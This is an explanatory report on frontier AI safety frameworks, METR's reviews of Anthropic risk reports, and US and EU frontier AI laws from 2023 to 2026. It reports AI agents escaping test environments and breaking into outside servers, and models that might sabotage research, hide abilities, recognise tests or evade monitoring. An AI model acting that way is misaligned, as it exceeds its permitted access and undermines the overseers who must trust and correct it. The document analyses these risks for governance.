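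The norm had spread from one company to sixteen in eight months, about as fast as the campaign against land mines at its quickest. Four more companies signed later, but only twelve of the twenty had published a framework by March 2025. xAI released a draft in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months, but took six months to publish it.

The AI companies gave up little by signing the Seoul commitments. NIH could enforce the Asilomar scientists' rules through its grants, but nobody had similar leverage over the companies. Each company also wrote its own thresholds, so it could meet its commitments by setting those thresholds high or changing them later.

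### What the companies changed

All three early frameworks have changed several times, and the companies' own texts show tightening and loosening, often in the same revision.

| Date | Company | Tightened or added | Loosened or dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Clearer thresholds, each tied to particular safeguards | Up to six months between rounds of tests, instead of three |
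| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Recommended security for each dangerous capability; an approach to models that deceive their overseers | |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Closer definition of the safeguards needed before release | Persuasion no longer a tracked danger; safeguards may change if a rival releases a dangerous model without them |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | | The new security standard no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
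| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | A threshold for harmful manipulation; more on models that might resist human control | |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases | The firm promise to pause training if safeguards fall behind |
| By August 2026 | Anthropic | More detailed wording of two thresholds | A narrower threshold for new biological weapons |

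OpenAI's clause about rivals drew criticism in 2025, but Anthropic's policy already had a similar footnote. Both companies reasoned that if a competitor has already introduced a danger, their own restraint adds little protection. That may be true of a single release, but if every company reasons this way, they will all end up following the least careful company's standard.

The largest retreat came in February 2026, when Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause training if its models outgrew its safeguards. Under the new policy, it would delay only if it both led the field and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. The company argued that the world would be no safer if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, and that tests were still too crude to show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold. Both arguments have some force. But the Seoul commitments contain no exception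 for a company that is behind its rivals, and the change replaced a rule that outsiders could check with a judgment by Anthropic's leaders.

By August Anthropic had also reworded its thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons, according to the list of changes in its *Risk Report* (2026). In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi objects that the weapons threshold now covers only models that can replace scarce human experts, which leaves out other routes to a weapon. He expects any leading company to rewrite a threshold if a seemingly harmless model crosses it, and to be cautious about an obviously dangerous model even if it has not crossed one. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions. On his account, people at the companies take the frameworks seriously but do not treat them as binding rules, so the frameworks' value depends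 on who is in charge.

### Risk reports in place of accident reports

In place of accumulated practice, AI companies and evaluators rely on capability tests, written risk reports and outside reviews of those reports.

The main reviewer is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit organisation in California. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed whether the company's models might act on their own in ways that led to catastrophe. The report was practice for duties that Anthropic's policy might later impose, and it rated the risk as very low but not fully negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low. In March 2026, while Anthropic was revising a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) reviewed it.

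METR (2026) was harsher in May, when it assessed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey of staff who used the model. METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the danger of research speeding up greatly before it became fully automatic. It would probably have rejected the conclusion from the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because people had by then used Opus 4.6 for some time without any public report that it had automated a key field, and because METR's own tests had found the model incapable of doing so.

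A few months of use therefore did more to settle the question than the company's written argument. Practice can accumulate quickly in this field, as it did with gene splicing. But learning from use can show that a model is harmless only after its release, and it works poorly for dangers that might appear suddenly.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of whether AI agents inside the companies might start running without permission. In October, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reported that outside testers had found weaknesses in how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents.

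### METR's review of October 2026

Anthropic published a 186-page risk report on 14 August 2026, covering its models as of 15 July. One section assessed whether a misaligned model (roughly, one acting on aims its developers would object to) could do catastrophic damage, for example by sabotaging safety research, hiding flaws in code, corrupting the training of later models or copying itself to computers outside the company. The assessment covered Claude Mythos 5 and a somewhat stronger model, known only as Model 2, that Anthropic uses internally and does not plan to release.

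The argument had eight claims, and the main steps were these:

1. The models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic already knows about does little harm.
3. Severe misalignment across many kinds of task is very unlikely, because training and testing would probably have revealed it.
4. Severe misalignment that appears only in particular circumstances is harder to exclude, but the expected harm from it is low.
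5. If a model did try something dangerous, monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage.

Taken together, the steps pointed to a very low risk, the rating Anthropic had given in February, but it chose "low" this time because it had become less certain. It also listed weaknesses in its case, including the possibility that the models hide their abilities better, or recognise tests more often, than it believed. As thezvi points out, Anthropic conceded that many of its other claims fail if the first is wrong. The report includes a review by Claude, which raised the worry that Anthropic might end up training its models to do well on the measures it uses to check them.

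On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which the reviewers called relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without access to the company's systems or staff comparable to an employee's. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes after hearing from the company.

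Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would show it if the risk were higher. Some examples in the internal version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

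The agreement is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. If a model is safe because it is weak, each gain in capability weakens the reason for confidence, whatever happens to the safeguards. Reactor regulators faced a similar problem in the 1960s, when cores outgrew their containment buildings.

Which harms are counted also matters. Anthropic counted only harm that a model causes intentionally, leaving out honest mistakes and sloppy code. Thezvi objects that the harm in the worst incident of the year was mostly incidental. In July OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, to get information they needed for a task. A threat model built around sabotage may not cover this kind of break-in.

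METR had much better access for its next assessment. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic describes the access it gave a METR team in October as employee-like. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. This disagreement is serious because the framework depends on the company recognising when a model has reached a threshold.

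METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its conclusions and disclose the redactions, but readers have to trust its judgment on the main points, much as the public once had to trust the Atomic Energy Commission's advisers.

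### Access without authority

Anthropic plans to go further and place evaluators inside the company permanently. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the idea to bank supervision, in which government examiners may work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture for the first such team, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's announcement, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report their findings.

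Money is an obvious difficulty. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, although the company thinks the money should come from a pooled fund or from government, and neither source exists yet. Accenture is also the largest corporate user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. The radio reporter Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, found widespread questions about both the science of these evaluations and the independence of the evaluators.

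Critics also doubt METR's independence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those people. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to decline the audit, that METR is too small for the job, and that Anthropic could take away any power METR has over it.

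METR's reviewers called their host's evidence inadequate in May and again in October, which they would hardly have done if they were merely being friendly. The point about authority is harder to answer. METR can only publish, while a bank examiner can rely on a law that lets the government fine or close the bank. The Atomic Energy Commission's safeguards committee was in a similar position during the Detroit dispute, until Congress gave it a legal footing in 1957. METR has secured some right to publish, but only by agreement.

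### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also depend on what employees are willing to tell them. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 9 October OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (CBS News, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The company cited a "breach of trust" and denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out. It did not publicly identify the information.

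The researchers give a different account, which ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) also covers. Korbak says the company told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but he says talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes the company fired the three of them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. They also fear that how OpenAI has described the dismissals will discourage colleagues from disagreeing openly.

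Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and both could be partly true, since a researcher may sincerely think that an evaluator needs a document while the company sincerely thinks that its rules forbid sharing it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) describes the case as a dispute over how staff may work with outside evaluators. An older field would probably have a written rule on what employees may give an inspector, and the law might protect employees who share what the rule allows. At AI companies, each company sets its own limits, and staff may learn where they are only after crossing them. Even if OpenAI's decision was fair, other employees now have a reason to tell METR less.

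### Learning, or getting used to it?

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied why NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986, although engineers had warned the night before that cold could make its rubber seals fail. The seals had eroded on earlier flights, and each time the shuttle came home safely, managers became more comfortable with the damage. Eventually, those who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that it was unsafe. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". People who repeatedly break a safety norm without disaster come to see the breach as normal, even if nobody involved is reckless or dishonest.

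Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies are prone to the same drift. They identify four causes:

- Commercial pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle.
- People take a run of releases without disaster as proof of safety.
- Warnings get stuck inside large organisations and never reach those who decide.
- Overseers grow too close to the people they oversee.

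Their example of the last is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Boeing employees had done much of the safety analysis on the regulator's behalf. Barkett and colleagues think AI companies have gone further, since they define, run and enforce their own tests. Boeing at least had decades of experience with its aircraft. Where no mature standard exists, whatever the companies usually do becomes the standard, and nobody may notice when they depart from it.

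Events in 2026 provide some evidence for this view. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* draws on the August risk report, in which Anthropic disclosed that the filters had not run on its contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic had introduced the filters as the main safeguard its framework required, but nobody corrected the gap for eleven months.

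The company also found that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the break-ins to poor operational security, along with the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic looked for such cases only after OpenAI's incident, and its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one from January.

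But people who have grown used to faults do not usually look for more. Anthropic found the missing case in August while collecting transcripts to give METR, so the prospect of outside review had already improved the search. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic published its failures and raised its own estimate of the risk. Thezvi, who had been sceptical about risk reports, changed his mind because Anthropic revealed much that it did not have to. Few industries have published this much about their own mistakes within three years of writing their first safety rules.

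Barkett and colleagues accept that most of the evidence fits both explanations, and that investigators can usually confirm this kind of drift only after a disaster. They also grant that AI developers think about these risks far more than NASA or Boeing did. As a partial test, they propose looking at what prompts companies to revise their policies. They would expect a learning company to change its rules in response to new safety information, and a drifting one to change them in response to competitors' moves.

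By that test the record is mixed. Google DeepMind's additions on manipulation and loss of control followed research on both, and Anthropic has written franker risk reports as its models have improved. OpenAI's clause about rivals is explicitly a response to competition. Anthropic relaxed its security standard for insiders eight days before the standard first applied to a model, which looks more like a response to a deadline than to something it had learned. Its decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause is the hardest to classify, because the company cited both its rivals' behaviour and what it had learned about the limits of its tests.

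The argument that practice is maturing is strongest on disclosure and weakest on consequences. Companies find and publish problems much faster than in 2023, and evaluators see more of the inside of a company than they did a year ago. But the company that made the mistake still decides what happens next. Barkett and colleagues recommend evaluators whom developers do not pay and cannot turn away at will. They also want each wider release of a model to require positive evidence of safety, judged by people who do not answer to those pushing for the release. No company has yet given an outsider the power to stop a release, so that would probably take a law.

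## Frontier AI: laws and proposed laws, 2023 to 2026

While AI companies were writing their safety frameworks, legislators in Europe and the United States were writing laws for the same models. Most of these laws require a company to publish a framework and follow it, but let the company decide most of its contents. The European Union was first, with a proposal that had no rules for general-purpose models.

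### Europe adds general-purpose models to a product law

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal followed the design of EU product-safety law, under which the maker of a lift or a toy shows that the product meets technical standards and puts a CE mark on it. It applied this approach to AI used for sensitive purposes, such as sorting job applicants, and banned a few uses. The duties depended on a system's purpose, so it was unclear which ones applied to a general-purpose model.

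OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, nineteen months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act. A week later, EU governments agreed on their version of the law, which left the details for general-purpose models to the Commission. The European Parliament wrote specific duties into its own version in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy asked for codes of conduct instead, partly to protect young companies such as France's Mistral. The deal reached in December 2023 kept legal duties but relied on a code of practice to explain how to meet them.

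The Act entered into force in August 2024. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it and have a policy for respecting copyright. Providers whose models carry "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the dangers, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) operations. A company can argue that a model above this threshold does not carry systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it as one that does. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law from Parliament, which is a stronger provision for revision than most rules of this kind have.

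Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the code, with comments from about a thousand participants. The law required them to finish by 2 May 2025, but they published it on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties took effect. The code's safety chapter lists four dangers that companies must assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation. Each company writes its own framework and decides how much risk is acceptable. It must report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

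Signing the code is voluntary, but it is the simplest way for a company to show that it obeys the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

The part of the Act that follows product law most closely, its rules for high-risk uses, has been delayed. Companies were due to comply in August 2026, but the rules leave most of the detail to technical standards, as product law does, and the European standards bodies had not finished writing those standards. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and EU lawmakers later settled on December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

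The Commission had no power to enforce the general-purpose duties in their first year. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that the Commission nevertheless reached an agreement with Anthropic, confirmed on 1 June, for access to the company's Mythos model. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

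The Act may soon face its first serious test. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after the break-ins by their AI agents during tests. Some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The Commission could reply that the exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions" and that these tests reached real servers. But the drafters were probably thinking of planned trials, not of laboratory tests that unintentionally reached outside systems.

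### A veto and three state laws

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire an auditor every year. The state could have sued over serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

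Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and their June 2025 report favoured disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, a much lighter law with the same 10²⁶ threshold.

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, follow it and explain any major change to it within thirty days. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within fifteen days, or within twenty-four hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, which matters after the dismissals at OpenAI. Courts can fine developers at most $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company that spends billions on training.

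New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The original text would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after legislators agreed to drop the ban and bring the text close to California's law. The act takes effect in January 2027. It requires incident reports within 72 hours and creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, the agency that wrote the BitLicense. The department has examiners and regularly imposes fines, but its experience is in financial regulation.

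Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in May 2026. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts it as the third state frontier law and finds that all three mainly cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. States often try out different rules, but three similar laws produce less evidence than three different ones would.

These statutes turn voluntary commitments into enforceable ones. A company that ignores its published framework breaks the law. But it still sets its own thresholds, as under the Seoul commitments, and it can rewrite the framework if it publishes its reasons. When Anthropic dropped its firm promise to pause training in February 2026, SB 53 was already in force and did not prevent the change.

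### Two orders and an accord

Federal policy began with an executive order President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the first American rule to rely on a compute threshold lasted fifteen months.

Republicans in Congress then tried to preempt state AI laws without a federal law to replace them. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing those laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it 99 to 1. In December Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. An executive order can't preempt a state law by itself, so the government has to persuade a court to block the laws or Congress to override them. The Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against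 Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law (Pillsbury 2026). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a single national standard.

On 2 June Trump signed a different kind of order, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) explains how the review works:

1. A group of agencies led by the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications, had sixty days to design secret tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.
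2. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to thirty days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together. They may include operators of critical infrastructure, which can use the model to strengthen their defences.

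An earlier, unsigned draft of the order allowed ninety days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. The order states that nothing in it authorises a compulsory licence.

Like the companies' capability tests, the NSA's tests are a closer proxy for danger than training compute. But they cover only cyberattacks, and companies may not know in advance whether a model will qualify. Because the criteria are secret, the public can't comment on them as it could on an ordinary regulation. Ropes & Gray also expects that a voluntary process with many participants could become a standard that large companies feel they can't ignore.

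In September a coalition ranging from Public Citizen to the free-market R Street Institute asked Trump to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that some parts may need to stay secret, but argues that a process known only to the largest companies could favour them over smaller and open-source developers. The Atomic Energy Commission had stronger reasons for secrecy and still lost public trust because of it.

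On 29 September the White House announced another executive order and an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan based on independent audits and internal controls. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them.

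The accord had no deadlines until December. The companies have now agreed to hire an outside auditor and form an internal safety-monitoring team by 31 December, and to set minimum internal standards for technical controls by 31 January 2027. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The task force that negotiated the deadlines is led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who ran the SEC during the boom in coin offerings.

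### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American bill began as part of the Great American AI Act, a draft released in June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The draft also covered job training, cybersecurity and international standards, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would have preempted certain state laws for three years. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project complained that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

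On 23 July the two sponsors and four colleagues introduced the frontier rules separately, as H.R. 9925. Erin Houchin, one of the six, pointed to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's test environment that week (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) adds duties as a company grows, based on the revenue and spending of the company and its affiliates over the previous three years.

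| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months |
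| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with a weapon that is not publicly available, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from its developer's or user's control. California's law has a very similar definition, so Congress would be borrowing it from a state statute less than a year old.

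This is a high bar. The break-in at Hugging Face involved a cyberattack and an escape, but nothing known about it suggests harm on that scale. The company would probably still have had to report it, because "loss of control" of a model counts as a critical safety incident whatever the damage. The bill allows 72 hours to report such an incident, or 24 hours to report it to a law enforcement agency if someone is in imminent danger. The public may also submit reports. From 2028, the new under secretary of commerce for AI security would send Congress a yearly summary of the reports with names removed, a small step toward the kind of incident record that aviation has.

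The auditor would check whether the company has followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. The verifier would check whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, and would report to the government and the company at least every six months. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours.

Much of this comes from financial auditing. Auditors must follow "generally accepted" approaches and can't have a financial interest in the company, and the company can't make their fee depend on the result. Verifiers must report any "material weakness", the accounting term for a serious flaw in financial controls. The rules on independence should carry over well. The requirement to use accepted methods is harder to apply, because AI auditors, unlike financial auditors, have hardly any professional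 standards to follow.

The verifier's standard of "acceptable" safety also has problems. A company meets it if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. Two honest verifiers could disagree enormously about both the benefits and the risk. A company could also defend a substantial risk by forecasting even larger benefits, such as new medicines. The Atomic Energy Commission approved the Detroit reactor on roughly this reasoning.

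The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the bill's emergency powers. The secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The company could demand a fast hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and then go to court. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day. The bill would also bar the rest of the federal government from restricting frontier models on these grounds.

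The expiry dates force officials to look again at evidence that may be weeks old. They would also let a developer wait out an order if the government could not prove its case in time. Since the developer would hold most of the evidence, the government's ability to prove its case would depend heavily on the verifiers.

### Six months to write the rules

The under secretary would have 180 days to complete regulations on the minimum contents of safety frameworks, the licensing of verifiers, and when a change to a model or framework is big enough to trigger new duties. If the president signed the bill on 1 January 2027, the regulations would be due at the end of June. Companies would need frameworks and auditors by January 2028. Very large developers would have to hire a verifier within a year of the first one being licensed, so the first assessments might not begin until the middle of 2028.

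Even that may be optimistic. Congress gave established bank regulators a year to write stablecoin rules, and the OCC was three months late. The new office would have six months, in a field with far less accumulated practice, and it would have to hire its staff first.

One of the bill's strengths is that it provides for revision. The under secretary would have to review the framework rules every year and could update them without a new statute. Applicants for a verifier's licence would have to explain how their methods will keep up with the technology, and verifiers would lose their licences if their methods became obsolete. Congress would receive a yearly report on whether verifiers were staying independent of the industry. NIH's first gene-splicing guidelines had no such provisions, and revising them took two years.

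The compute threshold is the exception. The under secretary must review it every two years, but may only raise it.

### Why operations may stop measuring danger

Legislators have good reasons to count training operations. A developer can estimate the number before training starts. Very large training runs need expensive data centres that are hard to hide, and models trained with more operations have generally been more capable. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that compute works best as a first filter for choosing which models deserve closer study. The same year Sara Hooker, then head of a research lab at the AI company Cohere, argued that the relation between compute and risk was too uncertain and changing too fast for a fixed threshold.

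One reason is that training methods improve. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability was halving about every eight months, with a plausible range from five to fourteen. If the halving continued at the middle rate, the compute needed to match a model first trained with 10²⁶ operations would be:

compute after *t* months = 10²⁶ × (1/2)^(*t*/8)

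After two years, training an equally capable model would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations, an eighth of the original amount, and after about 27 months it would take 10²⁵. A model as capable as one that Congress thought worth regulating could then fall outside the federal rule, and a little later outside the EU's presumption too. The Chinese company DeepSeek has already shown that this can happen. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train by outside estimates and performed about as well as leading American models on many tests.

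Developers can also improve a model without a large training run of their own. They can train a small model on a bigger one's answers, a method called distillation, or let a model spend more computing time on each problem after release. The FRONTIER Act counts the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but its definition does not mention the compute a larger model uses to produce training examples. The EU's AI Act includes the compute used to make synthetic training data in its total.

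Specialised models are another gap. Biden's order used a much lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, since a protein-design tool might be dangerous at a fraction of a chatbot's size. The FRONTIER Act covers only models trained on broad data for many tasks, so it would exclude such a tool whatever its size.

Which way the threshold should move depends on its purpose. If the aim is to supervise only the few most advanced models, the threshold should rise, because otherwise ordinary products will cross it and small firms will face duties meant for large ones. If the aim is to cover every model that could help build a weapon, it should fall as training becomes more efficient. The bill tells the under secretary to choose the level that best covers models that present catastrophic risk, and to take efficiency gains into account, but it allows only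 increases. The emergency powers don't cover models below the threshold either, because they apply only to frontier models. Reactor regulators could stop relying on thermal power once containment buildings had weakened its link with danger, but the under secretary would need a new act of Congress to set the threshold below 10²⁶.

The spending tiers are a second proxy, and they also have a weakness. A company must exceed both the revenue and the spending thresholds to leave the lowest tier, so a laboratory that raised billions from investors but sold nothing would stay there. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded in 2024 to build safe superintelligent AI, raised about $3 billion before it released any product.

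Regulators could instead use capability tests to decide which models to regulate, but they would have to test a model to find out whether it needed testing. The EU's combination seems better than either method alone. A threshold on the number of operations used in training covers most models automatically, and officials can add a dangerous model that falls below it.

### Rival bills and the retreat from preemption

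Reactions to the July bill were warmer than those to the June draft. In a statement collected by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, praised the bill's narrower preemption and called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date. Americans for Responsible Innovation took a more cautious view in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

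Preemption remained the main dispute. The July bill would have barred states from placing new obligations on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States could still have protected children and regulated how people use AI. Supporters wanted to avoid a "fifty-state patchwork", and companies already face different deadlines in California and New York. But a single weak federal rule would be hard to correct if Congress were as slow to revise it as it has been with email privacy law.

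In September, Senate negotiators worked on a draft bill that would have imposed a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026). It would also have overridden state laws. Two days after Stan's report, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further.

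On 16 October, Politico published another draft, which Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly because evaluators would need no licence and the government would have to convince a court before blocking a model. It would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Requiring the government to go to court first protects companies from arbitrary orders, but a judge may not have time to understand the evidence when a risk is imminent.

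Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and two new proposals go further. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Senator Adam Schiff has introduced the MONITOR Act. The table relies mainly on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) for the three latest texts.

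| Proposal | Who would check the models | How the government could stop one | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | Licensed private verifiers | Emergency orders of 45 and 90 days | Barred on the subjects it covers |
| Anthropic's draft, October | Evaluators without a licence | By showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk | Some overridden |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verifiers | Power to block dangerous models | Allowed |
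| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Power to block a release; emergency orders to halt | Allowed |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | No release without approval | Allowed |

In eighteen months, Congress went from considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws to considering three bills that would leave stronger state laws in force. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

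They object that the revised FRONTIER Act still sets no binding federal safety standards, so companies would still supply most of the content. Schiff's bill is closer to the licensing of reactors and medicines. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, which suggests that June's "voluntary" review now works much like an approval. But licensing depends on sound tests, and METR's reviewers had doubts about Anthropic's methods.

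The SAFE AI Act borrows most from bank supervision. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet federal standards, and developers would be liable for unintended harm their models did to outsiders. Liability would let courts build up practice case by case, as they did with Section 230, but only after somebody had been hurt. The bill would also let a federal agency limit how fast a company's models gain capability and require meaningful human oversight of development. Officials could use the oversight requirement to forbid fully automated AI research, but they would need a reliable measure of capability to enforce the limit on capability gains.

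In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs describes the proposal as a floor for the states that is "built to adapt as the technology changes". Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills but criticise its timetable, under which the emergency power would start almost at once and most other measures would wait eighteen months. Some delay is hard to avoid because the agency would have to compete with AI companies for evaluators. The Atomic Energy Commission's licensing staff had the same difficulty in 1955.

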